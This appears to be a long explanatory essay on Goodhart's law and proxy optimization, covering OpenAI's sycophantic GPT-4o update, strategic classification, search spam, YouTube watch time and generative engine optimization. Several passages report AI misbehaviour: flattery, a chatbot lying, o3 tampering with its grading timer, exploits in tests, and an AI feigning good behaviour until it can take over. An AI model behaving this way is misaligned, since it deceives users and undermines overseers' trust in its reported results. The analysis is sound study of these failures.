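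The company had some evidence that frequent use could be a bad sign. With researchers at MIT, it had surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. The correlation doesn't show that ChatGPT caused these outcomes, because unhappy people may use chatbots more. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, safety researchers suggested encouraging people in very long sessions to take breaks, but some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and the idea made no progress for months.

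None of this proves that OpenAI intended to make the model flatter users. Lambert says the view that it did is common among respected people in AI, but he disagrees and calls the flattery a training and evaluation error. He reports that people who train chatbot behaviour at the leading laboratories told him user retention isn't "remotely on their radar". That may well be true of them, but it doesn't rule out pressure from retention, because managers can choose versions by a metric that the staff who train the model don't care about.

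### If the reviewers could have blocked the launch

If the Model Behavior team had held a veto and used it, HH probably would not have reached everyone that week. But the team might not have used it, because blocking an update that has passed every formal test takes more confidence than saying it feels slightly off, as the testers had. The team might have had that confidence if the Slack discussion was as pointed as the three employees suggest, but this is doubtful if OpenAI's account is accurate.

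A veto would also have left GG in place. OpenAI had released GG in March through much the same process, and neither account describes an objection from the reviewers then. After HH failed, the company went back to GG instead of an older version to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

A veto could have prevented the few days of absurd flattery that made the news, but it would have done little about the longer problem, which is the subject of the most serious reports. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three deaths, and they describe harm continuing through the spring and summer. HH was available to everyone for only a few days of that period. How far ChatGPT caused the crises is disputed. Some doctors think chatbots can trigger or worsen such illness, while OpenAI and others told the Journal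 that the extent of AI's role isn't known.

### New launch rules and old targets

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. This comes close to the binding review that HH never faced. The company also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process. This was late, since its rival Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022 and, as Fortune noted during the rollback, OpenAI's own Model Spec, its guide to how models should behave, already included a rule against flattering users.

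OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, directly against sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), staff scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common in answers to free users and 75% less common in answers to paying users.

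The improvement is probably real, but if the same grader supplied both the reward and the test results, the model may partly have learned to avoid only the flattery that the grader could detect. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit of chatbots by outside researchers, gives some support for the improvement, finding that GPT-5 pushed back more and flattered less than GPT-4o in the ChatGPT interface. However, GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API, which software developers use, as in the chat interface. Results from one API connection also reversed within two months, so a single measurement may not describe the product people are using.

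Many users liked the change less than the auditors did and complained that GPT-5 was cold, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and wrote that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees cited by Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI met that goal. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) reports that ChatGPT missed a different target, one billion weekly users by the end of 2025.

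According to the Journal, Altman asked staff in December to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and said it should be at the top of LM Arena. Data of this kind had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. OpenAI said it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balanced this feedback with expert review and testing. The weights are not public, so outsiders can't check this. OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) estimated this at perhaps 100,000 people.

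Published tests from 2026 don't show whether the newer models flatter less. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) and *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) cover mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance in long simulated conversations, but their safety sections give no score for sycophancy. The tests count answers that break OpenAI's safety policies, and a chatbot can praise a bad business plan without breaking any of them.

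In the August launch, OpenAI again had to choose between conflicting results. In its deliberately difficult self-harm test conversations, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages complied with policy, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced. OpenAI called the decline statistically significant but launched the model, saying that experiments with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses. This was a better reason than it had for launching HH, because this time the company had checked the live test for harm and not only for approval. But serious self-harm conversations are rare, so a live experiment could easily miss an increase in undesirable responses to them. OpenAI said it would keep monitoring after launch and investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

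## When creators, spammers and search marketers do the optimizing

A ranking rule can stop working even when the model is frozen and the firm launches nothing new, because the people it ranks can change their behavior to raise their scores. Publishers and political parties reported doing this after Facebook's 2018 ranking change. Search marketers do it for a living, in a trade called search engine optimization (SEO).

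### Moving up to the line

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) discusses a finding that children whose parents own more books tend to do better at school. A school could use the number of books to choose among applicants, but parents who found out could fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

Hardt and colleagues treat this as a game in which the designer moves first. She publishes a rule f, and each person with features x then picks new features x′ to maximize

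f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the benefit the rule gives someone with features x′, and c(x, x′) is the cost of changing x into x′.

Suppose a website's front page lists every page that scores at least 10. A listing is worth $6 to the page's owner, and each point she adds to her score costs her $2. An owner with a score of 8 would spend $4 to reach 10 and gain $6, so she raises her score. An owner with a score of 6 would have to spend $8, so she doesn't. Everyone who starts above 7 and below 10 ends up at exactly 10. An owner who starts at exactly 7 would spend $6 to gain $6, and Hardt and colleagues assume that owners in that position don't raise their scores.

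If the original scores were a good guide to quality, the front page now shows many pages the designer didn't want. She can correct this by raising the line to 13. Pages that started at 10 or below then stay out, and the owners of pages that started between 10 and 13 raise their scores to 13. The selection is nearly perfect again, but the owners of some good pages have each spent up to 6 on points that didn't improve their pages.

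This correction works only if the designer knows how hard each change is to make. Assuming a standard conjecture in computer science, Hardt and colleagues prove that no efficient method can get close to the best rule when any pattern of difficulty is allowed. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) reaches a similar result for rules that only have to outperform slightly different ones.

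Designers can do better when they have a good idea of how hard it is for people to make the changes that would fool a classifier. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer who links to malware can't easily remove the link without defeating the purpose of the message. A classifier that accounted for such difficulties beat a standard one, even when the researchers had misjudged the difficulties and the spammers gamed it only a little. The researchers used real spam but modelled the spammers' responses instead of observing them.

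Secrecy is a weaker defence. As Hardt and colleagues point out, rules leak, and outsiders can often infer them from results.

### When the ranker retrains

Firms often respond to gaming by retraining the model on newer data. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study what happens when that data already reflects people's reactions to the previous model. They call a model stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model, and optimal if no other model would do better when each is tested on the data it would produce.

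The front-page example shows how these can differ. Suppose original scores are spread evenly and a page is good if it started at 10 or more. Each month the page owners decide again how many points to buy, and staff check the pages that have climbed to the cutoff. If most of those pages are poor, staff raise the cutoff by half a point.

| Line | Original scores of pages that climb to it | Share that are poor |
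|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 to 10 | 100% |
| 10.5 | 7.5 to 10.5 | 83% |
| 11 | 8 to 11 | 67% |
| 11.5 | 8.5 to 11.5 | 50% |

The process stops at 11.5. Rejecting everyone at the line would now remove as many good pages as poor ones, so staff see no reason in the data to raise it further. A line at 13 would still work much better, but staff could see this only by predicting how owners would respond to it.

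An example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues shows that a retrained model also differs from one that deliberately uses its influence. A bank charges higher interest to borrowers it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose a borrower's chance of default is 70% plus a tenth of the amount by which the bank's forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 70% then produces a default rate of 72%. Retraining raises the forecast to 72%, which raises the default rate to 72.2%, and both soon settle at about 72.2%.

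However, a forecast of 75% has the smallest expected squared error, even though only 72.5% of borrowers then default. The higher forecast pushes a few more people into default, which makes the outcomes easier to predict. Ordinary retraining doesn't lead to this forecast because it treats each batch of data as given. Like the nightly click predictor described earlier, the bank's model adjusts to its effect on people without exploiting it.

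Repeated retraining doesn't always settle on a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the measure of error is well behaved and people respond weakly enough to changes in the model. They also used real credit data to simulate a lender. Applicants could change features such as their number of open credit lines, but not their age, and the changes had no effect on whether they repaid. The lender's model settled within a few rounds of retraining if applicants responded weakly, and diverged if they responded strongly.

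### Gaming and real improvement

The simulated applicants could only game the lender, but people who want a better score can often earn it. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) give the example of a restaurant owner who wants to rank higher on a review site that uses reviews and visitor numbers. She can pay for fake reviews or fake visits, or she can improve the restaurant, which brings better reviews and more visitors.

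Suppose $1,000 spent on better food adds 3 points to the review score and 3 to the visitor score. The same money buys fake reviews worth 5 points on reviews alone, or fake visits worth 5 points on visitors alone. If the site weights the two scores equally, better food raises the overall score by 3 points and either kind of fraud raises it by 2.5, so the owner invests in food. If reviews count for 70%, fake reviews add 3.5 points and become the better investment.

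If fraud gets cheaper, so that $1,000 buys 7 points, no weighting of the scores will favour spending on food. The owner could split her money between fake reviews and fake visits and gain 3.5 points on each score. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove more generally that a designer can induce the effort she wants only if people can't get equal or better scores by moving that effort elsewhere. When she can induce it, a simple weighted sum of the scores is enough.

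The owner wants the same thing in every version of the example. Whether she puts her effort into cooking or cheating depends on the weights and on how hard it is to commit fraud. The site's designer sets the weights and can make fraud harder by policing it, and so has considerable influence over which option benefits the owner more.

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) uses cause and effect to distinguish gaming from improvement. Gaming changes the prediction but not the quality the designer cares about, while improvement changes both. Suppose an employer favours programmers who contribute to open-source software. Applicants who contribute more to impress the employer are improving if contributing makes them better programmers, but gaming the rule if good programmers merely tend to contribute more.

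An employer's past records could show the same correlation in either case. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule to encourage improvement is at least as hard as working out which features cause the outcome. A ranking model trained to find correlations may therefore be accurate at release and still encourage the wrong kind of effort.

They also acknowledge that calling something gaming often involves a moral judgement, usually from the point of view of whoever runs the system. In SEO, for example, a shop that describes its products in the words customers search for raises its ranking and also helps people find it.

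### Link spam, content farms and product reviews

Google's early ranking method treated links somewhat like votes, so a page ranked higher if many well-linked pages pointed to it. This worked well while people linked to pages for reasons unrelated to ranking. Once links were worth money, marketers built networks of sites mainly to link to other sites. Content farms published many cheap articles to match popular searches. Google responded with updates aimed at low-quality content (Panda, in 2011) and link schemes (Penguin, in 2012).

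Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) followed this contest for a year in *Is Google Getting Worse?*. They collected the top 20 results for 7,392 searches of the form "best headphones", repeating most of the collection about every two weeks until September 2023. They used Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results. They looked for affiliate links, which earn a website a commission when a reader clicks through to a shop or buys something. Such links aren't spam in themselves, but they give a reviewer a reason to put ranking ahead of honest testing.

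The researchers ran the same searches on ChatNoir, a research search engine that ranks pages mainly by matching words. They also sorted the sites that appeared most often by hand into types, including outright spam and "review farms", which mass-produce low-effort buying guides.

| Search engine | Results with affiliate links | Spam, as a share of frequent sites | Review farms, as a share of frequent sites |
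|---|---|---|---|
| Google, through Startpage | 29% | 9% | 16% |
| Bing | 42% | 23% | 15% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 31% | 15% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 3% | 10% |

Only 2.35% of pages in a large general sample of the web had affiliate links, compared with 29% of Google's results. This comparison makes Google look worse than it should, because the searches were for product reviews and only 7% of pages in the sample were reviews. According to the paper's abstract, a majority of search results use affiliate marketing, but the paper's figures don't support this.

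ChatNoir is a fairer comparison because it ran the same searches, and marketers have little reason to optimize for a research tool. Its lower share of spam suggests that commercial engines return so much spam partly because marketers target them. But ChatNoir also searched a smaller, fixed collection and found fewer reviews of any kind, so some of the difference may have other causes.

Pages near the top of Google and Bing had more affiliate links and more repetitive text, on average, than pages lower down. These averages follow rank very closely, but they don't predict where an individual page will appear. They also don't prove that affiliate links raise a page's rank, since sites that earn commissions can afford to spend more on SEO.

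Bevendorff and colleagues think a repeating cycle best describes the year as a whole. Several spam sites disappeared after Google's updates of August and September 2022, and affiliate pages slowly regained ground between updates. Google ended the year with somewhat less affiliate spam than it started with. Bing cut the number of affiliate links on its most link-heavy results by almost 70% between February and August 2023. Over the same year, text became more repetitive on all the commercial engines. In *It’s the worst quality results on Google I’ve seen* (Confino, 2024), an executive in the search business said that results had reached a 14-year low. The measurements only partly support this.

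It also became harder to tell spammers from respectable publishers. Magazines were the most common type of site among those newly appearing often in Google's results. Bevendorff and colleagues took this as a hint that a separate section of low-quality reviews can be a lucrative way for a magazine to support its main work. Search marketers use the term "parasite SEO" for the related practice of placing commercial pages on a trusted site to benefit from its ranking.

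Google prohibits this practice, and the European Commission has opened an investigation into how its policy affects publishers. Google called the investigation misguided in *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* and said that a German court had dismissed a similar claim. The dispute illustrates Miller and colleagues' point about moral judgement, because a publisher may see the practice as a legitimate source of income while Google sees it as gaming.

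### YouTube replaces views with watch time

Until 2012, YouTube's search results and suggestions favoured videos that attracted views, and a misleading title or thumbnail could attract a view as easily as a good video could. In its 2012 post *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube admitted that this had rewarded videos for getting clicks more than for interesting viewers. It began suggesting videos that increased the total time a viewer spent on the site, including time on later videos. Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views* dates this change to August, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Time Watched Now A YouTube Search Ranking Factor* (2012) reports that search followed in mid-October.

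Views immediately fell by 20%, according to YouTube's later account, *On YouTube's recommendation system*. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* reports that some creators phoned the company to say that something must be broken, and one complained of having to go back to work. Creators can't replace their whole catalogues overnight, so the immediate fall mostly reflects a different ranking of much the same videos. This helps with attribution because it isolates an effect of the ranker before outsiders had much time to adapt.

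Some creators tried to optimize for the metric but misunderstood it. YouTube's 2012 post mentions some who made their videos shorter so that viewers would watch a larger share of each one, and others who made them longer to collect more minutes. The company warned that both tactics might backfire. It didn't say how many creators used them.

Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, argued that YouTube's watch time metric encouraged conspiracy theories, because viewers who believe that the rest of the media is lying will keep watching YouTube. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, cite this as a case where watch time failed as a proxy for viewers' happiness. YouTube disagrees and says it has seen no evidence that "borderline" content, which includes conspiracy theories, is more engaging on average. It notes that flat-earth videos get far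 fewer views, on average, than other videos.

That answer doesn't settle whether watch time favoured the few conspiracy videos that held their audiences especially well. After YouTube started demoting borderline content in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time watching recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to. The recommender had been supplying much of the videos' audience, whatever people's reasons for making them.

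YouTube has since added surveys in which viewers rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts watch time as "valued" only if the rating is four or five. Few viewers answer, so a model predicts the ratings everyone else would have given. YouTube holds back some real answers to check the predictions. A creator can't change these predictions just by making a video longer, but they are still a proxy, and creators can learn which videos do well under them.

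### Creators in competition

Creators also compete with each other to have a platform recommend their posts, and *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models this competition. Each creator can put effort into quality, which readers like, and into tricks, which readers dislike but which raise engagement with less effort. Readers skip any post that would leave them worse off.

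Suppose an ordinary post is worth 1 to a reader. Each unit of quality adds 1 to its value and each unit of tricks subtracts 1, but both add 1 to engagement. A creator with 3 units of quality can add as many as 4 units of tricks before readers leave, and one with 5 can add as many as 6. Better posts therefore tend to contain more tricks, and Immorlica and colleagues found the same pattern in data from Twitter. That data can't confirm the explanation, since skilled writers may be better at both quality and tricks.

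If tricks take no effort, every creator in this example will use as many as the limit allows, and readers will gain nothing from even the best post. If the platform chose posts at random, creators would have no reason to bother with quality or tricks, and each post would be worth 1, so readers would be better off. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this can happen in their model, and that ranking by engagement can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality, once creators have responded.

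They also find that making tricks more expensive can lower the average quality of what people read. Roughly, creators competing for a recommendation will spend up to what it is worth. All of that spending goes into quality if tricks are free, but some goes into tricks if they are costly.

The model assumes that readers can judge a post before they open it. Clickbait works because they can't, so readers on a real platform may do worse than the model predicts. Ranking by quality is also an ideal, as Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge, since platforms can't always observe quality in their data.

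### Pages written for AI search

Search engines increasingly answer questions with a language model that summarizes web pages and cites some of them. This has led to generative engine optimization, which *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes as changing web content to make it more visible in AI answers. The paper cites an analysis of 68,879 Google searches in which 1% of users who saw an AI summary clicked a source it cited, while 15% of those who saw no summary clicked an ordinary result. The two groups may have asked different kinds of questions, but publishers who depend on visitors still have reason to worry.

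Outsiders can now automate much of the search for a ranker's weaknesses. Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, asked advanced language models to explain which sources AI search engines prefer, turned the explanations into rules, and rewrote pages to follow them. They report that the rewritten pages became more prominent while the answers stayed as useful. Language models do a lot of the work for both the publisher and the search engine, but the goal of raising a page's visibility comes from the publisher, not from the model that writes the answer.

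Other evidence on these methods is less favourable. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which text inserted into a page promoted a product in AI recommendations. It also cites a recent benchmark in which most such methods were ineffective or harmful, while ordinary SEO still worked. The results may differ because many experiments give the language model a fixed set of pages, whereas a live search engine must retrieve a page before its wording can influence the model's answer.

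Publishers who rewrite their pages also compete with others doing the same, which *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) tries to take into account. The researchers acknowledge in their ethics statement that people could misuse these rewriting techniques to degrade information, for example by inventing citations. They instructed their own rewriting software not to invent quotations, sources or figures, but other people's software may not have such instructions.

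Language models also make ordinary spam cheaper to produce. In the front-page example, if the cost of a point falls from 2 to 0.5, owners of pages up to 12 points below the line will move up, rather than only those within 3 points. Even a page with a score of zero can then reach the front page. Bevendorff and colleagues suspected that software had written some of the repetitive reviews they found, but they didn't test this. In March 2024 Google revised its spam policies to prohibit producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or software write them. Google therefore doesn't have to prove who wrote a page, but it does have to judge why someone published it.

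### Is the ranking model innocent?

In these failures, the marketers and creators meet the counterfactual test for an optimizer, and a frozen ranker does not. Much of the link spam and many of the fake reviews would never have existed if those people had been unable to respond to the ranker.

But the ranker can be part of the cause. Bing and DuckDuckGo often returned two to five times as many spam pages as Startpage for the same searches, although all three drew on the same web and faced many of the same spammers. The difference must lie largely in how the engines selected and filtered pages. Much of the failure depended on both the spammers' efforts and the engines' reliance on signals that spammers could exploit.

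Retraining can increase the ranker's contribution to the gaming. In its later account, YouTube described a viewer looking for a Wimbledon match who clicks on one video after another and finds only fans talking about it. A model trained on clicks would count each of those clicks as a success and rank similar videos higher, which would give creators more reason to make them. The creators would be exploiting the ranker while it learned from the results, but neither would have planned the outcome.

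An investigator can also mistake the recommender's own tendencies for outside manipulation. In one week of April 2019, Chaslot collected 84,695 YouTube videos and found that the recommender had promoted a video by the Russian state broadcaster RT from an unusually large number of other channels. Thomas and Uminsky report that he concluded Russians had become skilled at manipulating YouTube. He may be right, but the recommender might have promoted the video even if RT had not tailored it to the ranking. An investigator can't distinguish these explanations from a count of recommendations, but might be able to with a record of how RT changed its titles and topics as the ranking changed.

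## Goodhart's law by who is optimizing

Goodhart's law applies equally well to link spam, flattering chatbots and stolen test answers, so it does little to identify who caused a failure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides it into four mechanisms. Knowing which mechanism is involved helps in choosing a remedy, but only the adversarial mechanism gives any information about who was optimizing.

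### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant use "regulator" to mean anyone who wants a goal G but can see only a proxy M and relies on it. In the simplest case, the regulator accepts every option whose M reaches some threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimization makes the statistical relationship between M and G collapse. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, illustrates the mechanisms with height and basketball.

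In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus noise:

M = G + normal(μ, σ²)

Choosing options that score high on the metric M also selects for high noise, so the goal G tends to fall short of M. A basketball team that picks players by height will get some ability, but a random seven-foot man in his twenties is probably worse than the best player who is 6′3″. The winner's curse in A/B tests is another example.

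*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when high values of M lie outside the range where people observed M and G agreeing. One version has a breakpoint a:

G = M + x if M ≤ a, and G = M + y if M > a

Suppose an option is worth exactly its score up to a score of 10, but 20 less than its score above that. An option that scores 10 is worth 10, but one that scores 11 is worth −9, and someone who has seen only scores up to 10 has no warning of the drop. Height can also bring new problems at the extreme. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk. In another version, the relationship between score and worth never changes, but the regulator has learned a simplified form of it that is accurate only in the familiar range.

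In *causal* Goodhart, the regulator raises M in a way that doesn't also raise G. For example, someone who notices that good basketball players are tall might take up basketball to grow. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who changes students' grades, which raises the metric without anybody learning more. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests recognizing this kind of failure by whether it disappears when the regulator only picks out cases where the proxy is already high, as it does when someone looking for tall people chooses skilled basketball players.

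*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent with a different goal. In one model, the regulator's metric is M_R = G_R + X, where G_R is the regulator's goal and X is an error. The agent selects options by M_A = G_A × X, where G_A is the agent's own goal. For a search engine, X could be the number of links to a web page beyond what its quality deserves. A marketer makes sure that the pages with many surplus links sell her clients' products. When the search engine selects pages with a high M_R, it also selects pages that serve her goal.

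### Where each variant occurs

Regressional, extremal and causal failures can occur without an adversary. They require, respectively, a noisy score, an unfamiliar range of values, or a way to improve the proxy without advancing the goal. Any of these can mislead a learning algorithm, a product manager or a search marketer. The table groups cases from earlier sections by who was optimizing, with a model's training included under "Model".

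| Variant | Model | Firm | Outside actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | No documented failure | Firms add up the measured gains of winning launches | No documented failure |
| Extremal | Disputed: GPT-4o's flattery, after training on user ratings | No documented failure, though many small launches could add up to one | Networks of sites built mainly to link to other sites (also adversarial) |
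| Causal | Disputed: o3 tampers with its grader, in tests only | Facebook weakens clickbait penalties, and activity rises at first but is lower after two years | YouTube creators shorten videos so that viewers watch a larger share |
| Adversarial | Disputed: GPT-5.6 Sol's exploits, in tests only | Disputed: companies try many private variants on Chatbot Arena | Review farms mass-produce buying guides |

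The regressional cells are probably empty because the errors that belong in them do too little visible harm to make the news. Any ranker that puts its highest predictions first will overestimate those items on average, and a marketer can easily credit a rewrite for a lucky jump in rank.

GPT-4o's flattery is hard to classify as extremal or causal Goodhart. It was extremal if users' approval tracks usefulness for ordinary answers but not for very flattering ones. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which high reward goes with real quality early in training. The flattery was causal if useful answers merely tended to earn approval and the model learned another way to earn it during training. OpenAI hasn't published data that would distinguish the two explanations.

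A firm can be the outside actor when it competes on another organization's metric, as in the Chatbot Arena cell. That example is disputed because LMArena allowed private testing and considered it useful.

The table lists link networks as both extremal and adversarial because, as Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge, adversaries can exploit any of the other weaknesses. An investigator may need both kinds of label, since "adversarial" identifies a party and the others describe a mechanism. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarizes earlier research as finding that the gap between proxy and goal is "a property of the proxy, not the optimizer's intent". This is a fair description of failures without an opponent, but when there is one, the opponent's intent affects what the failure looks like. For example, a mattress seller and a state broadcaster would use the same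 weakness to promote different pages.

### A model that games its own reward

A system that can take control of its own reward signal may tamper with the signal instead of doing the work it was meant to reward. Demski and Garrabrant say this could be extremal Goodhart, because typical actions leave the signal alone while the highest scores tend to come from tampering. It could also be causal Goodhart, because tampering breaks the link between the signal and the behaviour people wanted. They also allow that it could be a fifth type.

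The answer depends on whether the model counts as a second party. The chatbot that lied about bookings need not count as one, because training produced the lie. Extremal and causal explanations cover that case without assuming that the chatbot had an aim.

o3's tampering with its timer resembles the teacher changing grades, which is causal if o3 is merely the developer's tool. But o3 worked out how an unfamiliar grader operated and, when asked, answered that its plan did not follow the user's intention. This is some evidence that it was acting as a party with an aim of its own, namely a high score.

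If so, the closest match is what Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect, after a possibly apocryphal story in which British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. The regulator adds the metric to the agent's goal, and the agent raises the metric in a way the regulator hadn't considered. The agent doesn't have to be hostile. Manheim and Garrabrant put agents with goals the regulator doesn't know about in a separate category. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the extreme case, an AI that behaves well in training only because it can't yet take over. The o3 tests don't provide evidence of that.

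When Gao and colleagues measured overoptimization in 2022, they set adversarial effects aside because their models, with at most 6 billion parameters, were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. In their best-of-n experiments, the true score R followed

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, R peaks when software picks the best of about 150 answers and is back to zero at the best of about 24 million. Normal noise alone can't cause this decline, and Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal effects. For example, a reward model trained on data in which longer answers are always better may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

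METR's tests of o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol show that some models can now do what Gao and colleagues left out. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) extends the problem from artificial rewards to real-world regulations, and finds that a model can learn during training to exploit loopholes without being prompted to. Gao and colleagues warned that their scaling laws might break down for such models. A model that discovers an exploit halfway through training could depart abruptly from a smooth curve, so the 2022 results are a poor basis for predicting when that would happen.

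### Light and heavy tails

In the earlier winner's-curse example, stricter selection always brought some real improvement because the errors were normally distributed. Such errors have a *light* tail, so large ones quickly become rare. An error above ten standard deviations is more than 10²² times rarer than one above a single standard deviation. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. Under a power law in which that chance falls as 1/x³, for example, an error ten times as large is only 1,000 times rarer.

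*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the harm depends on this difference. It assumes that the metric is M = G + ξ, where the error ξ is independent of the goal G, and that only the options with the highest M are kept. It calls Goodhart's law weak if further selection is useless and strong if it is harmful. The table applies the paper's rules of thumb for how selective one can safely be.

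| Correlation of proxy and goal | Normal error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Top 12% | Just under half |
| 0.95 | Top 1% | Top third |
| 0.99 | Top one in 50 billion | Top 14% |

Beyond these limits, a proxy with normally distributed errors is little help in identifying the best of the remaining options, although the goal still rises on average. With power-law errors, further selection can lower the goal, because the highest scores increasingly come from options with enormous errors.

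The power-law limits are conservative because they assume that the goal has a maximum and the error doesn't. In an example where the goal also followed a power law, harm appeared only when selection reached about one option in four million. If the goal has a sufficiently heavier tail than the error, the proxy works very well at the highest scores.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender that adjusts to a user whose tastes shift towards what she has seen. The metric used to choose among 100,000 versions overstated her resistance to this influence by a factor of ten. It still correlated at 0.8 with her true satisfaction, but the version it ranked highest gave her a satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version. They present this as suggestive, not compelling. The scoring formula allowed extreme values, since an exact match to her taste earned 100,000 points in one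 round and a miss by 0.1 earned about 100.

### Errors that depend on the goal

Errors are often related to the goal, as when flattery raises a chatbot's ratings and makes its advice worse. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) allows for this and defines three outcomes as selection becomes ever stricter. In the benign form, the proxy's correlation with the goal fades among the selected options, but the goal still rises to its maximum. In the weak form, the goal's average stays below some level short of its maximum. In the strong form, it falls to its minimum.

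If goal and error are jointly normal with mean zero, the goal's average among options scoring above a high threshold m is about

m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

Here a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error, and c is their covariance. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the effect is benign when the goal varies more than the error. Without that condition, even a light tail can be harmful. For example, if a is 1, b is 4 and c is −1.5, the formula gives −0.25m, so the goal falls as the score rises.

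They also construct a strong case in which options with a low goal value tend to have large, heavy-tailed errors. Surprisingly, a lighter tail makes the average goal value fall faster as the threshold rises. Among options scoring above 100, it is about 1/10,000 with one tail and about 1/1,000,000 with a lighter one. But only one option in a million scores above 100 in the lighter case, compared with one in 10,000 in the heavier case. When the same fraction of options is selected, the average goal value is about equally low in both cases, so this result isn't a reason to prefer heavy tails.

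None of these proofs depends on who is selecting. The items that score above a threshold could be the answers that training reinforces, the variants a firm launches or the pages a marketer keeps. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied both selection above a threshold and reinforcement learning with a penalty on KL divergence from the original model. In both cases, light-tailed errors independent of the goal allowed the goal to improve without limit, while heavy-tailed errors could leave it no better than before.

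The KL penalty can fail because exploiting rare, extreme rewards takes very little KL divergence. Suppose one answer in a million earns a mistaken reward of 10,000. Raising its frequency to one in 1,000 adds about 10 to the average reward but only about 0.006 nats of KL divergence. Almost all the other answers stay as they were.

Kwa and colleagues found that two open reward models looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. Scores from a timer like the one o3 disabled may not be light-tailed, because a program that seems to finish instantly can appear thousands of times faster than one timed correctly.

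Adversaries not only select from existing options but also add new ones designed to have large errors, so the error distribution may have a heavier tail after launch than engineers measured beforehand. Majka and El-Mhamdi leave malicious players to future work.

### Remedies by variant

*Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* argues that regressional and extremal failures are mistakes people should be able to avoid. With noise, the winning score will still exceed the true effect, but a firm can correct for this with shrinkage, which pulls each score towards the average and pulls noisier scores further. Suppose true effects have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A variant that scores 3 in a small test with an error variance of 3 has an expected effect of 3 × 1/(1 + 3) = 0.75. One that scores 2 in a large test with an error variance of 0.25 has an expected effect of 1.6 and is the better choice.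 Collecting more data reduces the error itself.

The remedy for extremal failures is to limit optimization. Demski and Garrabrant describe a *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the top fraction f of a trusted set of actions. If the average error across the whole set is at most c, the quantilizer overestimates its choice by at most c/f on average. With c = 0.1, the limit is 1 for the top tenth and 10 for the top hundredth. This bound holds for any shape of tail, which a KL penalty doesn't guarantee, but somebody must still find a set of actions to trust. A ceiling on the score also helps, and Facebook's ranking scores didn't have one.

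Another option is to update the reward model with fresh human feedback on the AI model's new outputs. In a simplified calculation by Gao and colleagues, this reduced the loss from extremal Goodhart effects but did not change the loss from regressional ones.

The remedy for causal errors is an experiment that raises the proxy for a random group and measures the goal separately. Ordinary A/B tests often randomize users but score the result with the proxy instead of measuring the goal.

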